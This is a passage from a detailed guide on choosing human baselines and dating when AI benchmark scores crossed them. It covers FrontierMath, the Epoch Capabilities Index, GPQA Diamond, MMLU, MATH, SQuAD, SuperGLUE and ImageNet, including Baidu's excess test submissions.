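The combined score counts a problem as solved if at least one team got it right. AI scored about half a problem above the average team and three problems below the combined score, so someone could support or deny the claim that AI had overtaken mathematicians by choosing which baseline to use.

The average score probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The combined score is somewhat generous, because it gives people eight attempts at each problem, while the AI system had one. Epoch AI concluded that a fair figure for these 23 problems was between 20% and 30%. The time limit may also have held people back. The system took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

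A baseline for the whole benchmark needs a further adjustment, because the competition had a different mix of problems. FrontierMath then had three tiers of difficulty. The hardest made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full set. Epoch AI calculated the teams' success rate in each tier and weighted the rates to match the full set:

adjusted score = 0.2 × (rate in Tier 1) + 0.4 × (rate in Tier 2) + 0.4 × (rate in Tier 3).

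The adjustment raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the competition had only three problems from Tier 2, so solving one more of them would raise a team's adjusted score by 13 points. Epoch AI could also check the method because it had tested o4-mini-medium on the full benchmark. The adjustment predicted a score of about 37%, but the model scored 19%.

Whether AI was ahead of people again depends on which scores a reader compares. The adjusted human average was 30%. AI scored 37% with the same adjustment and 19% without it. The safest comparison uses unadjusted scores for people and AI on the same 23 problems.

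Epoch AI nevertheless suggested 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark. That range describes uncertainty about one baseline, not a spread from weak mathematicians to strong ones, so the time AI takes to pass through it is not a traversal time. Even the date AI crossed 30% is uncertain, because OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini but Epoch AI measured 11%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in Epoch AI's tests, clearly above 30% but short of the adjusted combined score.

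OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in those tiers, which also complicates the interpretation of its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. The difference is not statistically significant, but a cautious analyst could use the 42% figure.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed a large share of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the proportion with errors at 42%. If the competition problems had errors at the same rate, about ten of the 23 were faulty. The eight problems the teams collectively solved might then be eight out of 13 sound ones, or 62%, and AI's five would be 38%. Because people and AI faced the same faulty problems, their ranking might well stay the same, but none of the human percentages from 2025 can serve as a baseline for scores on the new version.

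### How the Capabilities Index links old and new tests

A benchmark is informative for only part of AI's history, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to combine results from many benchmarks into one longer record. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

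The method gives every model *m* a capability, *C*ₘ. It gives every benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*ᵦ, and a slope, *α*ᵦ. The expected score is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, but each gain in capability adds less as the score approaches 100%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise in the middle. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

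To illustrate the linking with invented numbers, suppose the old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models A and B have scores on both tests, but model C has no score on the old one.

| Model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 88% | 3 |

1. The old test gives the capabilities of A and B. A score of 73% corresponds to a capability of 1, and 88% to a capability of 2.
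2. B scored 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must equal B's capability, which is 2.
3. A is one unit below that difficulty and scored 12%. The formula gives 12% only if the slope is 2.
4. With the difficulty and slope of the new test known, C's 88% gives it a capability of 3.

The two tests now share one scale, which is possible only because A and B took both. The formula can therefore predict that C would get about 95% on the old test, which it never took.

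Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the data at once. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses the same curve but a different statistical technique that gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single number.

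Epoch AI also prepares the scores first. On a multiple-choice test, it rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero, and if it knows that some questions are faulty, it makes the highest achievable score count as 100%. If *g* is the guessing score and *c* is the highest achievable score, a raw score *s* becomes

(*s* − *g*) / (*c* − *g*).

Rescaling sets the score from guessing to 0% and the highest achievable score to 100%. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25%, a raw score of 55% becomes 40%. On Tiers 1 to 3 of the old FrontierMath, where 43% of problems had errors, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would become 88%. Human scores need the same rescaling before anyone compares them with these numbers.

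The slope has a direct bearing on traversal times. If capability grows by *r* units a year, the time AI takes to go from a score of *s*₁ to a score of *s*₂ on a benchmark is

*T* = [ln(*s*₂ / (1 − *s*₂)) − ln(*s*₁ / (1 − *s*₁))] / (*α*ᵦ × *r*).

Ho and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.55 for the best models up to November 2025. At that rate, going from 60% to 90% (the human range in the invented bird test) would take 3.3 years on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and half as long on one with a slope of 2.

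Two of the hub's real benchmarks differ by even more. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. But AI needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A short traversal time can therefore result from a narrow spread of difficulty in the test as well as from fast progress.

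### Why the index has no human level

The zero and the unit of this scale are both arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes doesn't change the scores either.

Somebody therefore has to choose two fixed points for the scale. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither choice is based on human performance, so a value of 100 doesn't mean an average human, as it would in an IQ test, and 0 doesn't mean no ability.

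The scale has no top either. The curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a model can always have a higher capability than the last one, and a harder benchmark can reveal the difference. A human ceiling would have to come from human scores on the same tests. The index doesn't include any, although the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* has added some from the literature.

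Epoch AI recalculates the whole index scale when new results arrive, and warns that a model's value may therefore shift a little even if its own scores stay the same. Anyone who uses the index to date when a model first passed a threshold should record which edition they used.

Although the index has no human level, it can help find missing crossings. If a model has no score on a benchmark, a user can predict one from its index value and compare it with the human baseline. These predictions are rough, with a typical error of about ten percentage points when Ho and colleagues tested their formula on held-out scores. Some errors follow a pattern, as when the formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A prediction well above the baseline is a good reason to look for a missing result, but the crossing date should come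 from a real test.

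## Choosing and checking a human baseline

Databases usually list a human score as a bare percentage beside a benchmark's name. Several of the most repeated scores are not averages from a group of people who took the test. MMLU's expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, not a score anyone achieved, and the score for skilled non-experts on GPQA Diamond, 21.9%, is worse than guessing. Anyone dating a crossing should check how a human score was produced before using it.

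### What to look up

1. **The first source.** This is usually the paper that introduced the benchmark. Later accounts often garble it. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the AI Index that people answered multiple-choice questions for SQuAD, when in fact they had to mark the answer in a passage. Steel.dev's *GPQA Diamond* gives the number of tasks as 448, which is the size of the full GPQA set. Codesota lists the full set's human scores, 65% and 34%, under Diamond. If a figure has no traceable source, like the 87% for SWE-bench Verified, it shouldn't serve as a baseline.
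2. **The people.** How many took part, and how did the researchers choose them? In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list of human scores, the 72.4% for OSWorld comes from computer science students who didn't know the software in the test. It is neither a beginner's score nor an expert's.
3. **Pay and practice.** Badly paid people may rush, and people without practice may misunderstand what counts as a right answer.
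4. **Time and tools.** This includes web access, calculators and any limit per question.
5. **The questions.** People may have answered the whole test, a random sample, or a set that somebody chose for its difficulty.
6. **The statistic.** The score may be an average, a best result, a majority vote or an estimate. If five people each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a justification whenever the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI's.

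The procedure gives these results for the scores that databases repeat most:

| Human score | Who took the test | Questions | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 81.2% | People with a PhD in the subject, or studying for one | 198, chosen partly because experts got them right | Accuracy |
| GPQA Diamond, 69.7% | Experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | GPQA Diamond | Accuracy |
| GPQA Diamond, 21.9% | People with a PhD in another subject, or studying for one | 198, chosen partly because non-experts got them wrong | Accuracy |
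| MMLU, 89.8% | Nobody | None | An estimate from exam results and guesses |
| MMLU, 34.5% | Crowd workers | MMLU | Accuracy |
| MATH, 40% | One doctoral student | 20 random problems | One person's score |
| MATH, 90% | One olympiad gold medallist | The same 20 problems | One person's score |
| SQuAD 1.0, 86.8% F1 | Crowd workers | The whole test set | One worker's agreement with the others |
| SQuAD 2.0, 89.5% F1 | Crowd workers | The whole test set | Majority vote |
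| SuperGLUE, 89.8% | Several groups, mostly crowd workers | Often 100 per task | An average over eight tasks, mostly majority votes |

### GPQA Diamond's human scores

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they noticed afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite having full web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert reviewers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

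The human scores for Diamond seem to come from the same answers that were used to select its questions, which distorts them. Suppose three non-experts each have a 34% chance of getting any question right. If we keep only the questions that at least two of them got wrong, their score on those questions is about 20%, even if the questions are no harder than the rest. This is close to the 21.9% in the databases. Tempting wrong answers may also have pulled the score below the 25% expected from guessing. A new group of non-experts would probably score higher.

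The expert score of 81.2% has the opposite bias, because the selection removed many questions that experts got wrong. (Taken literally, the rule would have given the reviewers 100%, so the makers of GPQA must have applied it more loosely.)

According to *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI recruited the experts who scored 69.7% to answer GPQA Diamond questions as a comparison for its o1 model. They had no part in selecting the questions, so their score is probably the better guide to how a new expert would do, and 81.2% is a stricter target.

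The 81.2% is also the score of a panel of specialists, not one person, because the reviewers worked within their own fields. A physicist who took all of GPQA might score 65% in physics and 34% in each of the other two subjects, for a total of 44% if each subject had the same number of questions.

### How far the GPQA crossing date moves

These dated scores on GPQA Diamond show the effect of choosing one expert figure or the other:

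| Date | Model | Score | Above 69.7%? | Above 81.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | No | No |
| 12 September 2024 | o1 | 78% | Yes | No |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | 65% announced, 55% in Epoch AI's test | No | No |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | Yes | Yes |

On GPQA Diamond, AI passed OpenAI's experts on 12 September 2024 and GPQA's own reviewers in December, so the choice of baseline moves the crossing by about three months. It also explains why sources disagree about which language model first beat PhD-level scholars on the test. A news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* names o1 and Stanford HAI names o3, and each is right for the baseline it uses.

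The table's dates for o1 and o3 are announcement dates. On 12 September the public could use only an early version, o1-preview, and *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* noted that the full o1 was still unavailable. If o1-preview also scored above 69.7%, the September date holds for released models too. The dated version of o3 is from 16 April 2025, so AI had passed 81.2% by then. By release date, the two crossings could be up to seven months apart.

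Codesota's page makes it easy to use the full set's 65% by mistake, but doing so would not change the crossing date here, because no model in the table scored between 65% and 69.7% before o1 passed both.

However, GPQA Diamond can't be used to measure a traversal time, because GPT-4 already scored above both non-expert scores, 21.9% and 34%, when the benchmark came out. Random guessing would usually beat the lower score.

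### MMLU's estimated experts

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They estimated the expert score using the 95th-percentile score on the exams behind the questions where it was available. For the US medical licensing exam, this was about 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made an "educated guess". Their overall estimate was 89.8%.

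The 89.8% figure represents 57 excellent exam candidates, each in their own subject, and it relies on guesses too rough to justify the decimal place. Typical professionals would probably score lower, so using 89.8% as the baseline would give too late a date for when AI matched them.

The 34.5% came from real people, workers without special knowledge on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They would have scored 25% by guessing.

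AI had passed the crowd workers by the time MMLU came out in September 2020. The best model in the original paper, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The older GPT-2 scored only 32.4%, so the crossing may have happened shortly before, but MMLU's record starts too late to date it. Counting from September 2020 would give only a minimum for the traversal time.

### Six students and twenty problems

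The human scores for MATH come from a much smaller test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave six university students 20 random problems from the test set (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The students had an hour and had to do all calculations by hand.

| Student | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Dislikes mathematics | 8 |
| Neither likes nor dislikes it | 13 |
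| Likes it | 14 |
| Likes it | 15 |
| Several times in the USA Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |
| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |

Databases usually keep only two of the six students' scores, the doctoral student's 40% and the medallist's 90%. With so few problems, the doctoral student might have scored anywhere from about 22% to 61% on the full test, and the medallist from about 70% to 97%. The average of all six students was 72%, which is at least a less arbitrary middle level than any one person's score.

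The time limit also matters. The medallist lost marks only through small arithmetic errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought an expert with enough time could in theory get everything right. So 90% is a good mark for fast work by hand, but it isn't the limit of human ability.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists both scores as human baselines for MATH Level 5, but the students' problems came from all five levels, and the students would probably have done worse on Level 5 alone. Comparing their scores with Epoch AI's Level 5 results therefore makes the crossings look later than they were.

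MATH has one advantage over GPQA Diamond and MMLU: its record begins before AI entered the human range. The best model in the 2021 paper scored 6.9%, far below the weakest student. With AI scores from the full test, a compiler can date when AI reached the weakest student's score and when it reached the strongest student's.

Newer benchmarks sometimes describe their human participants much better. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, lists the competition medals and academic backgrounds of its human teams. One team included two International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists, and another consisted of five researchers with PhDs. Readers can tell from these profiles which team is a suitable baseline.

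### What SQuAD measured

The original *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) collected at least three answers to each test question from crowd workers, treated the second as the human attempt, and marked it against the others. People scored 77.0% for exact matches and 86.8% for F1. The workers earned $9 an hour, and the recommended speed was five questions every two minutes.

Most disagreements were about inessential words. One worker might mark "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The score therefore depends partly on how consistently people choose where a phrase begins and ends. An AI system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn the workers' habits, and could score higher than a person without understanding the passage any better.

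Other measurements gave quite different results:

| Human F1 on SQuAD | How it came about |
|---|---|
| 80.7% | A separate measurement by the makers of NewsQA, using another method |
| 86.8% | The original method on the test set |
| 90.5% | The original method on the development set |
| 91.2% | A later figure for the version 1.1 test set |

The best published system in *NewsQA* (2016) scored 77.8%, almost 13 points below the 90.5% human baseline but only about three points below the paper's own human baseline. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the 91.2% figure, which probably differs from the original 86.8% because the first experiments used version 1.0 of the data.

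The AI Index used the 91.2% baseline and dated AI's crossing to September 2018. But Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had already noted in June that some systems were beating people on exact matches, so the choice of metric moves the crossing by at least about three months. Their June remark also suggests that the OpenCodePapers table for the development set is missing some records, because its first reliable score above 77% is BERT's from October.

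SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage doesn't answer and changed how the human baseline was measured. Rajpurkar and colleagues pointed out that version 1.1 had probably underestimated human performance by using one person's answers. For version 2.0, workers gave an average of 4.8 answers per question, and the majority answer counted. This produced an F1 score of 89.5%, which AI passed in March 2019, according to the AI Index.

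The AI Index reports that AI took 25 months to surpass human performance on version 1.1 and ten months on version 2.0. Both periods start from an early AI score, so neither is a traversal time.

*FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart to SQuAD, avoids the arbitrary choice of the second answer by using each of three answers in turn as the human attempt and averaging the results.

### How SuperGLUE's average came about

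SuperGLUE's human score is 89.8%, which coincidentally matches MMLU's estimate. SuperGLUE is a collection of language tests that replaced an earlier one, GLUE, and its baseline follows GLUE's method.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) aimed for a conservative estimate of human performance on GLUE. For each task, crowd workers practised on 20 examples and then labelled up to 500 test examples. The human answer for each test example was the majority vote of five workers. The average score over nine tasks was 87.1.

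The best AI score rose from 83.9 on 24 May 2019 to 88.4 by early July, so a human average just 1.4 points higher would have postponed the crossing. There was some evidence that people could do better. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the crowd workers scored 66.4, whereas linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

Practice also affected the comparison. On one task, recognising duplicate Quora questions, BERT beat the workers by about nine percentage points in accuracy after training on 364,000 examples. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, it did worse than the workers. A compiler who wants to know how good AI had become can still count the first result, but it is weak evidence of whether AI or people learn the task faster.

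In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) took the human scores for four of their eight tasks from earlier papers. For the other four, they hired crowd workers at an average of $23.75 an hour, gave them up to 30 practice examples, and kept those who did at least as well as the median worker. Five workers then labelled each test example, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. For most of these tasks, the workers labelled a random sample of 100 examples.

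The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. Wang and colleagues left candidate tasks out of SuperGLUE if BERT had already beaten people on them or come close. On one excluded task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and people scored 84%. The exclusions made sense for a benchmark meant to leave room for improvement, but they ensured that people started ahead, so SuperGLUE's crossing date is too late to represent language tasks in general.

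### What the audits found

Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting a human test, then checked the baselines against it. They found that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough. Readers can't tell whether a badly documented score is accurate.

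The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab recommends the checklist but has lacked good data itself. Most of its human groups have scores on only two to four benchmarks. Its "skilled generalists" have four scores on technical benchmarks, including 21.9% on GPQA Diamond and the 40% wrongly attributed to MATH Level 5. The first probably makes the group look too weak and the second makes it look too strong, so the lab's early-2024 date for AI passing skilled generalists could be too early or too late.

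Kang and colleagues recorded 14 details for each of the 101 image benchmarks they reviewed. A language model found the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry. Of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for participants. Readers who follow step 4 of the procedure will therefore often find nothing, even in the original paper.

An audit of language benchmarks went further and looked at how the human tests worked. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SQuAD and SuperGLUE, including two extra diagnostic tests. The best AI systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests. Declerck and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that this made AI superhuman:

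- On seven of the ten tests, people answered only 3% to 40% of the questions that AI systems had to answer.
- The human scores mixed majority votes with individual averages.
- Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the original researchers reported it.
- Some official answers were wrong. In one case "Mass of the object" counted as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect.

Not all of these faults favour AI. Testing people on a random sample of the questions makes the human score less precise, but doesn't bias it up or down. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% on 100 examples and the best AI system in the audit scored 92.4% on all 3,245. The human score has a margin of error of about six points, so we can't tell who was ahead. Low pay and poor instructions probably lower human scores, which would make the estimated crossing date too early. Majority voting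 usually raises human scores, which makes the date later than it would be against an individual.

Declerck and colleagues also gave 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen six questions from a SuperGLUE task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Most participants disagreed with the official answer on three of the questions, and overall they agreed with it only 52% of the time. So even people interested in language can find some of the answers debatable. But six questions are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole test, especially as three of them also appear in the paper's lists of doubtful examples.

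Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman language understanding, but they didn't claim people were still better. Their most useful recommendation for dating crossings is to publish each person's answers. Anyone could then calculate the scores of the weakest and strongest participants and use them as the ends of a human range.

### When a rough baseline is good enough

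Collecting good human data takes a lot of time. At the pace of the MATH trial, one person would need 250 hours to work through all 5,000 test problems. Hendrycks and colleagues offered their small trial as a "rough but informative" comparison, which is a fair defence for many purposes. A fixed human baseline on a chart shows whether AI is improving and roughly how far it has come, even if the baseline is a few points too high or low.

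Whether it is good enough for a crossing date depends on how fast AI is improving when it gets there. If two plausible human scores differ by *Δh* points and AI gains *r* points a month, the choice between them moves the crossing by about

*Δt* = *Δh* / *r*.

On GPQA Diamond, *Δh* is 11.5 points. From November 2023 to December 2024, the best score in the table above rose by about 3.7 points a month, so this difference shifts the crossing by three months. Later progress was slower because few questions were left to get right. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.45%, so the best score had risen by only about 0.55 points a month since o3. At that pace, the same disagreement about human ability would have shifted the crossing by 21 months.

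| Case | Difference between human marks | AI's pace | Shift in the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match, when BERT appeared | 5.3 points (77.0%, from version 1.0, or 82.3%) | 9.5 points in a month | None |
| GPQA Diamond, 2023 to 2024 | 11.5 points | 3.7 points a month | 3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, at its later pace | 11.5 points | 0.55 points a month | 21 months |
| Chess, 1993 to 2006 | 100 rating points | 52 rating points a year | Nearly 2 years |

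In the SQuAD case, BERT passed both human scores at once, so the choice between them did not affect the crossing date in that table. The chess case, which uses the Swedish ratings from the EFF notebook, shows how a doubtful human level affects the date when progress is slow.

Fast progress does less to reduce the effect of an uncertain baseline on a traversal time. If AI improves steadily from a weak human score of 34%, it has to gain 35.7 points to reach a strong score of 69.7%, or 47.2 points to reach one of 81.2%. The larger gain takes 32% longer, however fast AI improves. A rough baseline is often good enough for finding the year of a crossing, but anyone comparing traversal times between tasks should calculate each one with every plausible human score and report the range.

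## Worked example: image recognition on ImageNet

AI Impacts' three-year traversal time for ImageNet depends on the scores of five untrained volunteers and one trained annotator. Other reasonable choices from the same human data give times from about six months to nearly six years. A later, more careful test found that well-trained people were still ahead of AI in early 2015, although the crossing is usually dated to that year.

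ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, its makers ran a yearly contest with 1,000 categories, such as "airliner" and "Airedale terrier". Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs and could check them on 50,000 validation images. The organisers then scored the systems on 100,000 test images whose labels they kept secret.

### How AI Impacts reached three years

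The contest's main metric was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a system's five guesses matched the official label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a system allowed only one guess could be marked wrong for naming the apple.

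If *C*ᵢ is the label of image *i*, and *c*ᵢ₁ to *c*ᵢ₅ are the five guesses, then

error = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ minⱼ *d*(*c*ᵢⱼ, *C*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of images and *d* is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Taking the minimum means that one correct guess is enough.

AI Impacts made its estimate in four steps:

1. Five people took the test through a web page by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, which is a top-5 error of 19%. This was the untrained level.
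2. The better of Russakovsky and colleagues' two annotators had an error of 5.1%. This was the trained level.
3. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 contest, was the first entrant to beat the untrained level.
4. ResNet, a much deeper network from Microsoft, beat the trained level in 2015. Subtracting 2012 from 2015 gives three years.

AI Impacts acknowledged that the volunteers who provided the human data weren't a random sample and worked under different conditions. They had no time limit, so how long they spent on each image depended on their patience. AI Impacts also noted that nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do, because people don't practice ImageNet as a hobby.

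### The two trained annotators

Russakovsky and colleagues built an interface that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with similar categories close together and 13 example photographs for each. The annotators practised on validation images and then labelled a random sample of test images, at about one a minute. Images of some dog breeds and bird species took several minutes.

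| | Annotator A1 | Annotator A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| Approximate 95% margin of error | ±1.1 points | ±4 points |
| Error of GoogLeNet, the best AI system of 2014, on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The widely repeated "human" score of 5.1% comes from a single annotator, A1. In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, Karlsson identifies A1 as Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford.

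A2 did much worse, and almost half of A2's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. The best of AI Impacts' untrained volunteers had an error of 11%, slightly lower than A2's. This shows how little separates the "trained" and "untrained" groups, though it doesn't prove that A2 was worse at the task, because the volunteers worked under different conditions.

A1's mistakes suggest that more practice would have helped. About 37% came from confusing similar categories, such as dog breeds, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. None came from failing to recognise a small or thin object, which caused 21% of GoogLeNet's errors.

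Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and both were wrong on five of them. Russakovsky and colleagues used this to estimate an error of 2.4% for an "optimistic" human. The estimate is generous, because two people have up to ten guesses between them, and very imprecise, because it depends on only five images.

### What the EFF notebook includes and omits

Eckersley and Nasser's notebook has nine ImageNet scores. The table below adds five results that it lacks, all measured on the test images.

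| Date | System | Top-5 error | In the notebook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | Yes |
| 26 October 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | Yes |
| 13 October 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | Yes |
| 14 November 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Yes |
| 18 August 2014 | VGG | 7.4% | Yes |
| 18 August 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | No |
| January 2015 | Deep Image, earlier result | 6.0% | No |
| February 2015 | PReLU-nets | 4.94% | No |
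| February 2015 | Batch Normalization | 4.82% | No |
| 10 April 2015 | Deep Image, later result | 4.6% | Yes, marked "withdrawn" |
| 10 December 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | Yes |
| February 2016 | Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet | 3.1% | No |
| 26 September 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | Yes |
| 21 July 2017 | SE-ResNet152 | 2.3% | Yes |

GoogLeNet's absence looks like a copying mistake. The official 2014 results on the ImageNet site list the same entries twice, ordered first by how well they located objects and then by how well they named them. VGG is at the top of the first list, with a classification error of 7.405%, and GoogLeNet is at the top of the second, with 6.656%. Someone probably copied the top row of the first list. Another VGG entry had a slightly lower classification error, 7.325%.

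The two missing results from February 2015 matter more because they are the first valid ones below 5.1%. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported 4.94% for a combination of six networks and wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first result to surpass human performance on the challenge. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82% later the same month, also with six networks. Both teams got their scores from the contest's test server, but neither result was a contest entry. The notebook mostly lists contest winners, which would explain why it omits these results.

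If a user ignores the withdrawn entry, the notebook's first score below 5.1% is ResNet's, from December 2015, ten months after the actual crossing. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) also reported a record set outside the contest, but its absence from the notebook doesn't change the crossing date for any of the human levels here.

### Why Baidu's entry was withdrawn

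The withdrawn score came from the Chinese company Baidu. *Deep Image* (2015) reports it as 4.58% and dates it to May 2015, while the notebook dates it to 10 April.

Teams could submit results to the test server at most twice a week. In a statement of 2 June, the ImageNet organisers (2015) said that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed fewer than 50. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days in March.

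Extra submissions are an advantage because each one reveals a test score, so a team can try many versions of a system and keep whichever happens to suit the test images. With 100,000 images, picking the luckiest of 200 equally good versions would improve the score by only about 0.2 points. A team that used each score to design its next version could gain more, but the final score would not show how much.

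Baidu added an apology to the paper, and VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* quotes the apology. According to AIwire (2015), the company dismissed the team's leader, who denied breaking any rules.

Accepting the 4.58% would date the crossing to April or May 2015, depending on the source, but the February results make that figure unnecessary. Baidu's earlier 5.98%, which He and colleagues cite, probably also falls within the period of excess submissions, but it was above 5.1% anyway.

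### How the traversal time depends on the people

The next table shows recalculated traversal times, with the weakest, median and strongest volunteers as the lower level and A2, A1 and the "optimistic" pair as the upper level. All columns use every valid score above, except the one restricted to the notebook.

| Lower level | AI passes it | To A2 (12.0%), November 2013 | To A1 (5.1%), February 2015 | To A1, using only the notebook, December 2015 | To the pair (2.4%), July 2017 |
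|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest volunteer (26%) | October 2011 | 2 years 1 month | 3 years 3 months | 4 years 1 month | 5 years 9 months |
| Median volunteer (19%) | October 2012 | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 2 months | 4 years 9 months |
| Strongest volunteer (11%) | August 2014 | None | 6 months | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 11 months |

One cell has no traversal time because the strongest volunteer did better than A2, so the lower level would be above the upper one.

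With AI Impacts' own human levels, the best estimate of the time AI took to go from the median volunteer to A1 is two years and four months. AI Impacts got three years partly because it rounded to calendar years and partly because it used ResNet, which appeared ten months after AI first beat A1. Because of the gaps between records, AI could have passed the median volunteer at any time after October 2011 and A1 at any time after August 2014. The true figure with these levels could be anywhere from about one year and ten months to three years and three months.

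The choice of volunteer has a larger effect. Using the strongest volunteer instead of the weakest cuts the time to reach A1 from over three years to six months, even though all five were untrained. AI Impacts sensibly uses the median, but the median of five self-paced attempts by friends is a rough guide to what most people would score.

Two of the crossings in the table are very close. XRCE's error of 25.77% in 2011 narrowly beat the weakest volunteer's 26%. If that volunteer's error had been 25%, the crossing would move to October 2012. The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and 90 in 2012, so XRCE wasn't tested on quite the same categories as later systems. The other close case is the strongest volunteer's error of 11%, which is a rounded figure. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that Clarifai narrowly missed it,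 with an error of 11.2% when trained on outside data.

A1's score has a margin of error too. If A1's true error rate was 4.0%, the low end of the range, AI didn't pass it until December 2015. "Delving Deep into Rectifiers" reported an error rate in February 2015 that was only 0.16 points below A1's, a difference of about a seventh of A1's margin of error.

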